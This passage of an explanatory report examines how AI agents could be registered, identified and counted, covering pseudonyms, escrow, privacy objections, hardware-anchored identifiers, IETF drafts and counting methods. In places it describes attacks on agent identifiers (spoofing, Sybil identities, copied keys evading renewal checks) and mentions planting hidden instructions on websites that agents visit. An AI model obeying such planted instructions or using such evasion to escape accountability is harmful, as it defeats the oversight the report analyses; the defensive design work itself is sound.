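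A stale field harms tracing only when somebody investigates that agent, but errors in a count of active agents accumulate. Suppose a deployer starts 1,000 instances a day and each runs for an hour, so about 42 are active at any moment. If 1 per cent of entries never receive an end time, the registry gains 10 dead entries a day, and after 100 days it will show about 1,042 active instances instead of 42. The error is easy to spot because the count keeps rising while the number of new instances stays level. Closing any entry after a few missed signals would remove most of the error, but some working agents would then disappear from the count when they lost their connection.

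### Who may read what

Few people need to see a whole entry. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, distinguishes parties that receive an identifier while dealing with an agent, such as shops and other agents, from those that obtain it afterwards, such as auditors and regulators. It suggests showing each group only the attributes it needs.

The public could see totals and perhaps the names of deployers. ERC-8004, by contrast, lets anyone browse its entries. This makes outside checks easy, but it would be unsuitable for recording the medical tasks an agent does for a patient.

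A counterparty, anyone who deals with the agent, needs a little more. A glove supplier needs to know that the order helper's credential is valid and that it may spend enough for this order. The supplier doesn't need to know the clinic's whole budget, which it could use to set its price. Under the proposal from Hadfield and colleagues, the supplier could ignore identity for a small order, confirm that an identifier exists for a larger one, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile when more is at stake.

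The registry keeper needs to update entries and answer these queries, but someone else could hold the principal's name. A regulator who wants a count needs the times, model, parent and limits of every instance, but no names. A random number for each principal would show how many people or companies the agents serve. A court needs the principal's name, usually for one agent or a few.

Counting agents therefore requires access to less sensitive fields across many records, while tracing an agent requires access to very sensitive fields in only a few. A registry keeper can grant the two kinds of access separately, but removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. If only one agent in the country is allowed to order a certain rare drug, its access field could identify the hospital.

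An investigation may start months after an agent has stopped, so the registry needs a rule for how long to keep old entries. Chan and colleagues do not specify a retention period, but they point out that financial institutions must keep records for fixed periods. The registry keeper could store names separately and delete them when the retention period ends, while keeping the anonymous times and totals for longer.

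### Pseudonyms and escrow, step by step

A supplier can recognise a returning customer without learning its name. Under a system of pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, each counterparty receives a different identifier for the same customer. Hadfield and colleagues make such identifiers the basis of their proposal. One simple method uses a secret key that only the registry keeper holds:

pseudonym = F(secret key, principal, counterparty)

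F is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the principal.

Northgate registers with the registry and proves who it is. When its agent contacts the glove supplier, the registry keeper calculates a pseudonym for that pair, such as K51. The supplier sees K51 on every later order and can block it if Northgate stops paying. When the agent contacts a maker of dental chairs, the registry keeper calculates a different pseudonym, R08. If the two suppliers compare their customer lists, they can't connect K51 with R08. But if the agent using K51 commits fraud, the glove supplier can take the identifier to the registry keeper, who can find Northgate's name.

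The formula gives all of Northgate's agents the same pseudonym at one supplier. If the registry keeper used the instance as an input instead of the principal, each agent would have its own pseudonym. This would protect Northgate better, but a supplier couldn't recognise Northgate after it left a debt unpaid. Either way, anyone who added up the suppliers' lists could count the same clinic or agent several times.

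The suppliers may still identify Northgate from its delivery address or bank card. The registry keeper can also link K51 to R08, so its database is a tempting target. Hadfield and colleagues therefore suggest data escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the sensitive information and releases some or all of it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm.

A Chinese system splits this information between two government agencies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it works for an individual:

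1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity, including with a face scan. It sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center.
2. The person links an agent to that reference by registering the agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential.
3. When a service demands proof, the agent shows that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps a record of the call but doesn't learn the name or the reference number.
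4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to give up the reference number. It must then order the Ministry to match that number to a name.

A thief who copied one agency's database would get either names or agents, but not both. However, both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority with power over both from combining their records. He et al., who include the system's builders, acknowledge this limit. They wrote before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they had no figures on how often anyone had traced a person.

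They also used pseudonyms differently from the Northgate example. The reference number is private to the two agencies, but the agent shows the same public identifier to every service. Services can therefore pool their records and build a detailed profile of the agent, though without its owner's name. The Center can link all of one person's agents. Giving each agent a new reference number would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to trace or block all of that person's agents together.

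Escrow can also lead to the wrong person. Somebody could pay a stranger to pass the identity check once and then link any number of agents to that stranger. Even if the trace worked as designed, it would find someone who knew nothing about the fraud.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes letting users create their own identifiers and present a new one in each interaction. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the identifier belongs to someone the system has approved and not since banned, without revealing who. This would protect people from a nosy registry keeper much better than escrow. But unless the designers added a way to undo the anonymity, a court couldn't trace an identifier to a person, and the keeper couldn't tell whether a thousand identifiers belonged to a thousand agents or to one.

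### The privacy objections

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a writer on digital identity, asks why anyone wants to identify agents in the first place. Heather Flanagan wrote it after engineers at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, met in November 2026 to discuss auditing agents, with scope and privacy on the agenda. A service may want to know which software it is dealing with, which running instance, or which person is behind it, and these are separate facts. It may need none of them. For example, a shop can often check that an agent has authority to buy something without learning who gave that authority.

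The sample record contains all three kinds of identity, and one could reveal another. Flanagan imagines somebody who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. That request reveals much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. An agent that works for the same person for years could leave a record of their health, money and plans. Chan and colleagues compare this with cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, and warn that businesses or political groups could try to influence the agent as well as watch it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that a leaked activity log could show criminals which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents visit. The criminals could then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

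Pairwise pseudonyms are good protection against tracking across services, as long as addresses and payment details don't identify the person. Giving an agent its own identifier may even improve on current practice. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Estonia's plan is meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. Neither measure prevents the registry keeper from following a long-lived agent from one job to the next.

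A second worry is that the record will keep growing. Chan and colleagues expect that once identifiers exist, people will press for more information to go with them, especially if certain patterns of activity appear to predict abuse. Counting adds to this pressure, since only the first five fields in the sample record are needed for tracing and the other nine are there mainly for the count. Hadfield and colleagues say that IDs should generally limit the data they collect, with clear rules about who may use it and why. That is sensible, but a regulator could later relax the rules, so it would be safer never to collect some fields. The agent's goal is a good candidate, since it is highly revealing and isn't needed for the count.

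Government overreach is the most serious objection, because a registry that covers every agent would show what a large part of the population is doing. Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that loss of anonymity could put whistleblowers at risk and discourage people from expressing new ideas. He and colleagues expect that a power to trace people for serious crimes could spread to minor offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. Under their system, the person traced isn't notified during legal proceedings, and no single body can check both agencies' logs from start to finish.

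They reply that agents that can commit fraud must be traceable to a person in some way, so the choice is how to limit the tracing. They recommend independent oversight, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics on their use, but the Chinese system doesn't yet guarantee any of these. They also accept that escrow is suitable only where courts can restrain the government, which would rule it out in many countries. Even in the others, the next government could pass a law removing that restraint while the records remained.

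Privacy also hurts victims, because a person defrauded by an agent can't look up its owner and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this restriction because lookups by private parties would also help those the system is meant to keep out, such as prying service operators and apps that pool their records to work out who owns an agent. The argument is persuasive for large frauds, but the police may never request a trace for a 40-dollar loss.

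The remaining objection is that people could be unfairly refused service. Suppose 5 per cent of agents whose principals have no credit history commit fraud, compared with 1 per cent of other agents. A shop that refuses the first group will turn away 19 honest customers for every fraudster. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of ranking and cite abusive-language detection software that was biased against African American English. An error in the registry could do even more harm, because one decision to revoke a person's credentials could stop all their agents at once. The Chinese system allows this, and He and colleagues say that its rules on appeals are still unsettled.

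Pseudonyms may help by hiding details that a shop could misuse, but people who refuse to register can still lose out. If most agents deal only with others that have identifiers, a voluntary system will become hard to avoid. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to accept agents without identifiers, perhaps at a slower rate. Loosemore would put safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo a purchase. A shop could apply these to every customer, including one whose agent it has mistaken for a person.

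## Issuing an identifier and proving which agent holds it

A registry entry is useful only if its identifier stays with the right agent. If a fraudster's agent can present `buyer-4:7003`, the identifier of Northgate's order helper, a supplier may bill the clinic for gloves it never ordered. The registry keeper needs a safe way to issue identifiers, and anyone dealing with an agent needs a way to check that the identifier it presents is its own.

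The standard way for an agent to prove that it holds an identifier is a public-key signature. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature, a string that fits only one message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can produce one without the private key. To test an agent, a supplier sends it a random number to sign. Recording the reply doesn't help a thief, because the next supplier will send a different number. The supplier must also know which public key goes with which identifier, so an issuer that it already trusts signs a statement linking the two, called a certificate.

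### Altered, forged and misused identifiers

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID, which they define as an identifier together with its attributes. One is tampering, in which an attacker changes the ID on its way to the supplier, for example by raising a spending limit from 300 dollars to 3,000. TLS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic, defends well against this because the recipient's software detects any change made in transit.

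In ID spoofing, the attacker invents an ID and claims that Restocka, the clinic's deployer, issued it. Restocka can prevent this by signing every ID it issues, since the attacker can't produce Restocka's signature. A trusted third party may have to confirm that the public key used to check the signatures belongs to Restocka.

In instance spoofing, an attacker takes a genuine ID from the order helper and uses it for a different agent. The ID is unaltered and Restocka's signature is valid, so neither TLS nor the signature exposes the fraud. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to the agent's output and cite C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and other content. If the order helper signed each purchase order together with its ID, nobody could move the ID to another order.

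Instance spoofing is the hardest of these attacks to prevent because the binding proves only that some program with access to the private key signed the order, not which one. Restocka can guard its own signing key in one well-protected place, but the order helper needs access to its key while it reads websites and messages from strangers. An attacker may be able to copy the key or trick the helper into signing a bad order. A user can also lend an identifier on purpose.

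A service that relies too heavily on IDs could accuse the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to show where the system failed, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### One identifier for many agents, or many for one person

Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can duplicate an agent's files or its access key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. If someone copies an agent's software and private key, two agents share one identifier and both will pass every test, so counting identifiers gives too low a number of agents.

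It is just as easy to make the count too high. A laptop can quickly generate thousands of key pairs, so if an issuer asks only for a public key, one person can obtain thousands of identifiers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A registry with 1,000 identifiers could represent 1,000 agents, 100 agents with ten identifiers each, or 10,000 agents with ten sharing each identifier.

Decentralised identifiers make the second error more likely. An agent's software derives such an identifier from the agent's public key, and a linked document, often recorded on a blockchain, lists the key and ways to reach the agent. Nobody has to approve the identifier. Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits agents, because people copy and retire them very quickly across platforms that have no registrar in common.

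They also prove a theorem about what they call Sybil and impersonation resistance. An attacker who presents another agent's identifier must forge that agent's signature, which is practically impossible without the private key. An attacker who presents a new identifier passes the test, but only under that new identity. The proof is sound for impersonation, but Ramil and colleagues say it doesn't cover the mass creation of identities. They rely on the cost of registering to limit that, although they assume elsewhere that attackers can register at negligible cost. The theorem also excludes attackers who have the private key, so it doesn't cover copies either.

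Otsuka and colleagues describe a variant that puts a fingerprint of the model and software version into the linked document. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity, so the fingerprint would reveal a swapped model but not an identical copy.

A strict issuer is hard to justify for self-run agents, because their users have no deployer to vouch for them and could be locked out of services that demand IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks that the applicant controls a domain name, and domain names usually cost money. Agents have no equivalent, so an issuer that wants to limit false identities must tie each identifier to something scarce. The two most detailed designs tie identifiers to people and computer chips.

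### An identifier tied to a person

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system for agents that run on people's own devices. Users register their agents with a central service, the provider. For a user called Alice, it works as follows:

1. Alice chooses her email address as her user name, creates a signing key and obtains a certificate for it. An outside identity service confirms to the provider that she is a real person.
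2. She names her agent, which gives it an identifier such as `alice@example.com:calendar`. She also enters the device's name, its internet address and the port, a number that directs traffic to one program on the device.
3. Her software generates the agent's keys, including a batch of one-time keys that other agents will need to contact it. Alice signs the public keys and the device details.
4. She sends them to the provider with a contact policy, which lists the agents that may approach hers and how often. The private keys stay with the agent.
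5. The provider checks that the identifier and the device details are unique, verifies the signatures and stores the entry. It then returns its own signature as proof of registration.

An agent that wants to contact Alice's agent asks the provider, which checks her policy and gives the agent a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a shared secret. Alice's agent then issues a token that expires after a fixed time or number of requests. Until the token expires, the two agents communicate directly.

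Syros and colleagues found that the provider took 194 milliseconds to register a user and 213 milliseconds to register an agent. The protocol added 0.165 seconds to each task when the two agents were in Asia and Europe, the provider was on the US west coast and each token was limited to ten requests. That was about 0.3 per cent of the time needed to schedule a meeting, 0.6 per cent for an expense report and less than 0.1 per cent for a blog post.

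These delays hardly matter to someone who registers a few agents, but they matter more for agents that multiply quickly. Dong and colleagues copied live sandboxes in at most 5.1 milliseconds each, so registering a copy this way would take at least 40 times as long as making it. A bigger obstacle is that only an authenticated human user can register an agent, so Maria's travel assistant couldn't register the four helpers it starts.

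Syros and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself. The copy can't register, so it inherits its parent's identifier and keys and can do no more than the parent could. This protects well against harm because the copies also share the parent's quotas. Suppose a hotel's contact policy allows Maria's agent 15 one-time keys, each of which gets it a token for 10 requests. The agent and its copies can then make 150 requests in total, however many copies there are, but the registry would still show only one agent.

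The design is less convincing on Sybil attacks. Syros and colleagues say that it prevents them because every agent must have a unique registration, but the steps don't limit how many agents one person may register. The device details must be unique, but the user chooses the device's name, and a single internet address has more than 65,000 ports. One verified person could therefore register tens of thousands of agents that don't exist. An investigator could trace them all to that person, so the weakness affects the count of agents much more than tracing. A cap on agents per person would be easy to add, though it would restrict companies that have good reason to run thousands.

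In tests with eight hostile agents, the system blocked seven, including one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth held a valid token and could act only until the token expired. The tests assumed that attackers can't extract private keys or get past the human check, so they are weak evidence that the system would stop someone who can do either.

### An identifier tied to a chip

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) relies on scarce hardware instead. The October 2026 version gives each agent a permanent identifier such as `urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`. It ends with 20 random consonants in groups of five, which allow about 3.76 × 10²⁵ combinations. Identifiers have no vowels or digits in this part, so they can't spell words or look like famous numbers. Drake worries that people would otherwise register in bulk and keep the attractive ones. An agent can also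 have a separate, memorable handle, such as `crusty`.

The registry's entry includes the identifier, the enrolment time, the agent's anchors and whether the agent is still operating, but not its model, principal or parent. The identifier is the same for every service, unlike a pairwise pseudonym, so services can compare their records of an agent.

Each identity belongs to one of five tiers, which describe how well the agent's key is protected and not how well the agent behaves.

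| Tier | Where the private key is | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's security chip | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or plug-in security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A virtual chip or protected key from a cloud company | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

An identity can move up from a lower tier, but it must permanently give up its old key, which would otherwise remain an easier target for attackers. The enclave label doesn't guarantee that a key is inside the protected area. Some devices can't prove this to an outsider, and the registrar may then accept the applicant's word, so an ordinary software key could receive the label too.

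Enrolment with a security chip, or TPM, is the most demanding route:

1. The manufacturer has built a secret into the chip, from which the chip derives an endorsement key, and has signed a certificate for that key. The registrar, the company that handles enrolment, checks the certificate against a list of approved manufacturers.
2. The registrar encrypts a random number so that only this chip can recover it. The chip and the registrar use the number to authenticate the messages that follow.
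3. The registrar tells the chip to derive its endorsement key again from a fixed recipe, and compares the result with the certificate. One chip can hold several certified keys, and this step stops the owner from using each of them to get another identity.
4. The registrar tells the chip to create a signing key that can't leave it. The agent will use this key to prove its identity.
5. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the endorsement key and sends it to the registry operator, which runs the central database. The operator refuses the application if another identity already has that fingerprint, and otherwise issues an identifier.

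After enrolment, the agent uses its signing key to get access tokens from the registrar, which have a suggested lifetime of five minutes. Every request must also include a fresh signature, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Drake's company, 1id.com, runs a beta version that handles all five tiers. The beta still uses an earlier chip check, and the procedure above has only been tested in a trial on four chips.

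In the sovereign and portable tiers, an anchor can support only one identity and can't be reused after the owner retires that identity. Someone who buys a second-hand computer may therefore be unable to use its chip as an anchor. An identity can have several anchors, though, such as a laptop's chip and a backup token.

The rule makes false identities much more expensive. At 30 dollars per security token, 10,000 false identities would cost 300,000 dollars instead of almost nothing. That would stop most petty fraudsters, though not a government. The declared tier remains free and is limited only by the registrars' volume caps, so anyone counting identities should count each tier separately.

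Drake divides the work as the domain name system does. A governance authority sets policy and approves registrars and chip manufacturers. A single registry operator maintains the database, and registrars compete to enrol agents. There can be only one operator because, with two separate registries, the same chip could get an identity from each.

Registrars are the weak point because a dishonest one could invent fingerprints and pass off software keys as keys held in chips. The operator would notice a repeated fingerprint but not a randomly generated one, and Drake concedes that the central check doesn't limit the damage. The reliability of the count would depend on audits of the registrars as much as on the chips.

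Most unusually, no administrator can revoke an agent's identity. Only someone with the agent's own key can retire it, whereas China's scheme lets officials revoke credentials. The authority can suspend a registrar, which interrupts service to all of that registrar's agents until they move to another one, but it can't act against an individual agent. Drake wants to keep agents from losing their identities the way website owners can lose a domain name when it expires or somebody suspends it.

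A known fraudster's agent would therefore keep a valid identifier, and each service would have to decide for itself whether to block it. This is defensible for tracing, because the agent's history stays attached to one name, but it is worse for counting. If the owner loses the only device that holds the key, nobody can sign the request to retire the identity, and the registry will list the agent as operating forever, even after it has stopped running.

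### What chips can and cannot count

Hardware anchors limit how many false identities a person can create, but they are poorly suited to counting instances. Suppose a deployer has ten servers, each running 2,000 instances. It could enrol one identity with ten anchors, or ten identities with one anchor each. It could also enrol all 20,000 instances separately in the virtual tier, which doesn't require separate devices. The rules allow all three options, so the same agents could appear in the registry as 1, 10 or 20,000 identities.

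Drake intends the identifier for each "independently accountable actor", not for every running copy. Drake relies on identities being expensive rather than on a fixed number per device. A deployer could plug in a security token for each extra identity, but nobody is likely to attach 2,000 of them to a server. A manufacturer could also certify a new key for an old chip.

Anchors solve only part of the copying problem. Someone who copies an agent to another computer can't take the key, which is an improvement on software keys. But all 2,000 instances on one server can use the same chip to sign their messages. A copy elsewhere could also send its messages back to the original computer for a signature, if the software there allows it. Drake acknowledges that malware on the original computer can use the key without extracting it.

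A cloud customer often gets a virtual chip, which the cloud company's software can create at will, so the agent's identity falls into the virtual tier. The strictest tiers therefore suit an agent that someone runs on their own laptop better than the large deployments where counting agents matters most.

### Short-lived credentials for each instance

A better arrangement would use the anchor to identify the server or deployer and give each instance its own temporary credential. Much of the technology exists. SPIFFE is a standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues the credentials. A SPIRE component on each machine examines a program before giving it a credential, and can check which user account it runs under, which software package it came from and which cloud machine it is on. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE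 and related standards in production. Drake also expects such credentials to sit beneath the permanent identity.

In Restocka's case, the server would hold the anchored identity. When the purchasing agent started its order helper, the helper would generate a new key, and the server's issuing software would sign a certificate listing the helper's identifier, its parent, its model and an expiry time ten minutes away. The helper would have to keep renewing the certificate while it ran.

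This would do three things that an anchor can't. Suppliers could tell the order helper from the price helper even though both run on one server. A stolen key would stop working within minutes. An instance that crashed would drop out of the count when its certificate expired, even if no one reported the crash. The load seems manageable, since 20,000 instances renewing every ten minutes would make about 33 requests a second.

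Copying remains a problem because a copy of a live sandbox includes whatever is in its memory. If an operator turns one sandbox into 64, all 64 start with the same key. The issuer could allow each certificate to be renewed only once. If the original and a copy both tried to renew, the second request would reveal the copy, and the issuer could give it a new identifier. The copies could avoid detection by having one of them renew and share the new certificate with the rest. A safer design would keep the key outside the sandbox and require every copy to request a new key before it contacts anyone.

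The deployer could still cheat, because it controls the issuing software. It could give the same certificate to a hundred instances, or give a single instance a hundred certificates. The anchor would make the deployer answerable for a false count but wouldn't prevent one. To detect it, somebody would have to compare the number of certificates with other evidence, such as the computing power in use.

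More generally, Otsuka and colleagues note that these credentials identify the running program but not the model inside it, its instructions or what it will do next. An agent with a valid certificate may already be following hidden instructions from a stranger. The model version in Restocka's certificate would therefore be the deployer's claim, and anyone counting instances by model would need to verify it separately.

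### Standards work after the November 2026 meeting

Flanagan reports that the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE working groups held a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026. OAuth is the standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without sharing the password, and WIMSE works on identifying software that runs across several systems. OAuth gives each app a client identifier, and the groups discussed whether it refers to the software or to one running instance of it. The ambiguity is harder to ignore when an agent starts a subagent. Flanagan does not report an agreed solution.

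WIMSE had already begun addressing the distinction. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), presenters at a June meeting argued that agents are ordinary running software and that engineers should combine existing standards before inventing new ones. By July, according to the IETF's notes, the group's architecture draft distinguished a workload, meaning a running program or service, from an instance of it. Another of its drafts was close to a final review within the group.

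The presenters' view matches that of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. It applies WIMSE and OAuth to agents without proposing a new protocol, which should make adoption easier, but the work is unfinished. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an earlier version in April, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

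The two proposals most useful for counting are both by the engineer McGuinness. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a signed token that identifies to a server which instance of an app is requesting access. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) applies this token to platforms where one client identifier covers many agents at once. Each instance would have its own identifier, vouched for by a separate attesting service, along with details of its platform, model and software environment. The profile also includes rules for recording a chain of subagents. It would supply several of the fields that a count needs, though only for agents that request access through OAuth.

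Another session at the November meeting was on AUDIT, a proposal for tracing what agents do across different services. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed it in May because existing methods made such agents hard to hold accountable. Kühlewind requested an exploratory meeting, the usual step before the IETF creates a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the November programme included a session on AUDIT. The proposal is mainly about reconstructing who did what, so it would help investigators more than anyone trying to count agents.

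Most of these documents are far from being standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. An individual draft, one that no IETF group has adopted, has no official standing. Drake's registry, both of McGuinness's proposals and the paper by Kasselman and colleagues are individual drafts. A company could implement any of them now, but other companies would not have to accept the identifiers it issued.

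Older systems are another obstacle. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the AUDIT proposal on the WIMSE mailing list, asked how to follow a chain of agents when one link uses a cookie or a plain API key instead of OAuth. The many organisations whose agents share keys would also have to replace those keys before they could use any of these drafts to tell their instances apart.

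## Turning the records into a count

Once every instance has its own identifier, the registry keeper must decide whether to count all the agents started over a period or only those running at one moment. A busy deployer may start millions of agents in a day but have only a few thousand running at noon. The daily figure shows how much work people give to agents, while the running count shows how many agents could act or fail together at that moment.

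### From starts to a running count

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the two numbers. It comes from the study of queues, but it applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves:

average number running = rate of starts × average lifetime

As an invented example, suppose 2 million agents start each day and each runs for six minutes. Together they run for 12 million minutes a day. Dividing that by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives an average of about 8,300 agents running at once.

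2,000,000 × 6 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 8,333 agents running at once

This is an average, and the peak may be much higher. If all 2 million started during an eight-hour working day, about 25,000 would be running at any time in those hours and almost none at night.

A few long-lived agents can greatly increase the running count. Suppose one agent in every thousand runs for three weeks, perhaps watching a supplier's prices, while the rest still finish in six minutes. If 2,000 of these long-lived agents start each day, 42,000 will eventually be running at once, along with about 8,300 short-lived ones. The running count rises from 8,333 to about 50,300, although daily starts haven't changed and a typical agent still lasts six minutes. The formula must therefore use the mean lifetime, which is now about 36 minutes, rather than the median.

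The mean lifetime is easy to get wrong because agents that are still running have no final lifetime to average. A week after the first three-week agents start, 14,000 of them are running and none has finished. A registry keeper who averaged only completed lifetimes would still get six minutes and report 8,333 agents instead of the true total of about 22,300. Counting open entries directly avoids this problem, and Little's law is a useful check on the count. If the two figures differ for long, either the lifetimes are wrong or some entries should have been closed.

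### Finding out that an agent has stopped

The registry keeper can learn that an agent has stopped from an end notice, which the agent or its host sends on shutting down, or from missed signals, as in the draft standard by Gosmar and colleagues. The keeper can also let each registration expire unless the agent renews it.

Little's law applies to entries as well as agents, so the number of open entries depends on how long each stays open, even if its agent stopped long before. The table uses the same 2 million six-minute agents and assumes 1 per cent crash without sending an end notice.

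| When an entry closes | Open entries when 8,333 agents are running | What happens to a live agent that goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| On an end notice | About 28,000 after a day and 148,000 after a week | It stays in the count |
| One hour after the last registration or renewal | About 83,300 | It drops out if it misses a renewal |
| On an end notice or after that hour, whichever comes first | About 9,100 | It drops out if it misses a renewal |
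| On an end notice or after three minutes without a signal | Fewer than 8,400 | It drops out after three minutes |

The strictest rule gives the best count of short-lived agents but is the most likely to drop live ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human. An agent that has waited all night for approval may send nothing, but it can still spend money once somebody approves. The host's software should therefore send the signal, even when the agent is idle.

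The registry keeper also has to decide whether a waiting agent counts as running. If each six-minute agent also waited 54 minutes for a person, including the wait would raise the count from 8,333 to about 83,300. Reporting working and waiting agents separately would be clearest.

A broken connection at a large deployer could remove thousands of live agents from the count at once, which would look like a mass shutdown. The keeper could list them as unreachable instead. With 8,000 agents confirmed and 400 unreachable, it would report a range of 8,000 to 8,400. An agent that reconnects should get its old entry back, because a new one would inflate the number of starts.

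Microsoft's registry, Agent 365, suggests how far a list of agents can differ from the number at work. The blog CalcSnippets, summarising the company's March 2026 announcement, reports that Microsoft could see more than 500,000 internal agents, which together produced just over 65,000 responses a day. At most about 13 per cent of the agents therefore responded on an average day. Some may do useful work without producing a response, so the share at work could be higher. Microsoft's IT department reports a total of more than 100,000 agents, and the two totals may differ in date or in what they include. According to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026), the registry helps administrators find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner.

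A re-registration deadline can clear out old entries that nobody cares enough to renew, even if it was set for another reason. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), Microsoft, which wanted to manage all agents in one place, gave administrators from 1 May to 15 June to register their agents through a new system. Any they missed would then stop working. However, a useful agent will also stop if its owner misses the notice.

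### Merging lists

Several companies may have a record of the same agent. When Northgate's order helper buys gloves, the developer sees requests to its model, the cloud company sees a program on its machines, and the payment company sees a purchase. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer can generally see everything an agent produces, while a company that provides a tool sees only what concerns that tool.

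Suppose the developer lists 6,000 active agents, the cloud company 5,000 and the payment company 3,000. The lists add up to 14,000, but if every agent on the two shorter lists is also on the developer's, there are only 6,000 agents. The registry keeper can't tell where the true number falls in that range unless the lists have a field in common, which database engineers call a shared key. The instance identifier is the obvious choice. The keeper combines the lists, removes duplicate identifiers and counts what remains, perhaps 7,300.

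This works only if the agent presents the same identifier to all three companies and each company records it. Matching entries by customer and time would be a poor substitute, because Northgate may have several helpers running in the same minute. Merging two helpers' records would make the count too low, and failing to match two records of the same helper would make it too high.

Merging also can't reveal an agent that nobody recorded separately. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If nobody notices that the order helper was created, all three companies may record its work under its parent.

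How hard it is to agree on a type of identifier depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, shared environments in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single company can impose one type of identifier on all its agents, and the members of a marketplace can agree on one, but no one has the authority to require one on the open internet.

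Hadfield and colleagues recommend pairwise pseudonyms, which differ from one service to the next and so make merging the records even harder. Suppose the registry keeper issues a separate pseudonym for each instance, and 8,333 running agents each deal with four services. The services then hold about 33,000 different pseudonyms and can't tell whether these belong to 33,000 agents or 8,333.

The registry keeper has to merge the services' lists because only it can link each pseudonym to an instance. It can replace the pseudonyms with instance identifiers, delete the duplicates and give a regulator only the total. But doing this would show the keeper which services each agent had visited. It could usually avoid this by counting its own open entries and asking for the services' lists only during an occasional audit.

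### Adding up what agents can do

A regulator may care less about the number of agents than about what they could do. If each agent in the running example can spend up to 50 dollars, the 8,333 agents running at any moment could spend about 417,000 dollars between them. The 2 million that start in a day could spend 100 million dollars. Both are upper limits, since they assume that every agent has its own 50 dollars and hasn't spent any of it yet.

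The amount at risk in a failure depends on how quickly somebody can stop the agents. If a fault affects all of them and the deployer halts them after an hour, the loss could involve both the agents already running when the fault appeared and the 83,333 that started during that hour.

(8,333 + 83,333) × 50 dollars ≈ 4.6 million dollars

A regulator who looked only at the running count would underestimate this by a factor of 11. For short-lived agents, the rate of starts and the time it takes to halt them can matter more than the number running.

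A budget that a parent shares with its descendants must enter the total only once, so the registry keeper should follow each descendant's parent links up to the entry that holds the money. If the 8,333 agents form about 1,667 families, each with a parent and four helpers that all spend from the parent's 50 dollars, the amount at risk is about 83,000 dollars, not 417,000. If the parent ends first and a helper can still spend, the balance must stay in the total.

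An overall cap needs similar treatment. If a company limits its agents to a combined 10,000 dollars, they can't add more than that to the total, however many separate budgets they have.

Other powers don't add up in this way. If a thousand agents can read the same patient database, only one database is at risk. The registry keeper should count the different systems that agents can reach and record how many agents can reach each one.

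### Totals reported by developers

Developers could do these calculations themselves and report only the results, which would avoid a central list of every instance. The results would fit naturally in the quarterly "model deployment cards" that Hadfield and colleagues propose, with some of the information public and some restricted to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues say that developers already have most of the suggested data, and they expect that if one company publishes a card, others will feel pressure to follow.

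A card could include how long models can run autonomously, but a running count would also require the number of agents that started, their average lifetime and the most that ran at once. The peak matters because a quarterly average can hide a short spike. If 100,000 agents ran for one hour and 8,333 ran for the rest of the quarter, the average would be only about 42 higher than without the spike.

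Totals from different companies also can't be merged. If a developer reports 5,000 agents and a deployer reports 4,000, the real number could be anywhere from 5,000 to 9,000, because the reports contain no identifiers to show which agents were counted twice.

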